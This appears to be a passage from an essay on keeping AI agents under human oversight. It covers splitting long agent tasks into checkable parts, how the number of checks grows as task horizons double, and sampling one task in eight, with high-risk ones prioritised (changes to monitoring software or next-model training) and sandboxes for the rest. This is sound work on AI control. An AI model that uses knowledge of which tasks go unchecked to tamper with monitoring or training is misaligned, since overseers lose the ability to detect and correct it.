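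That plan needs people who can tell whether the solution is any good. In a passage that thezvi quotes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano also doubts that risk assessment and governance are mature enough to detect when things start to go wrong. Supervised division could help with both, even if most commercial work no longer used it by then. A company could require its agents to do safety research in parts that people can check, and accept that this research goes more slowly than the rest.

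According to Mother Jones, most researchers who worry about such extreme risks expect them in a few years rather than a few months, and by then a temporary scheme would be unworkable. If horizons keep doubling every four months, the longest tasks will need 128 one-hour checks after one year, 1,024 after two and 8,192 after three. A company that can manage at most 128 checks would have to abandon or change its method around the time these researchers expect the danger to begin.

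The company could make the scheme last longer by checking only some of the long tasks. After one year, hourly checks on one long task in eight would bring the average back to 16 checks per task. The company would choose the tasks that could do the most damage, such as changes to the monitoring software or to the training of the next model. It would need tested sandboxes for the other seven, because nobody would be checking those as they ran.
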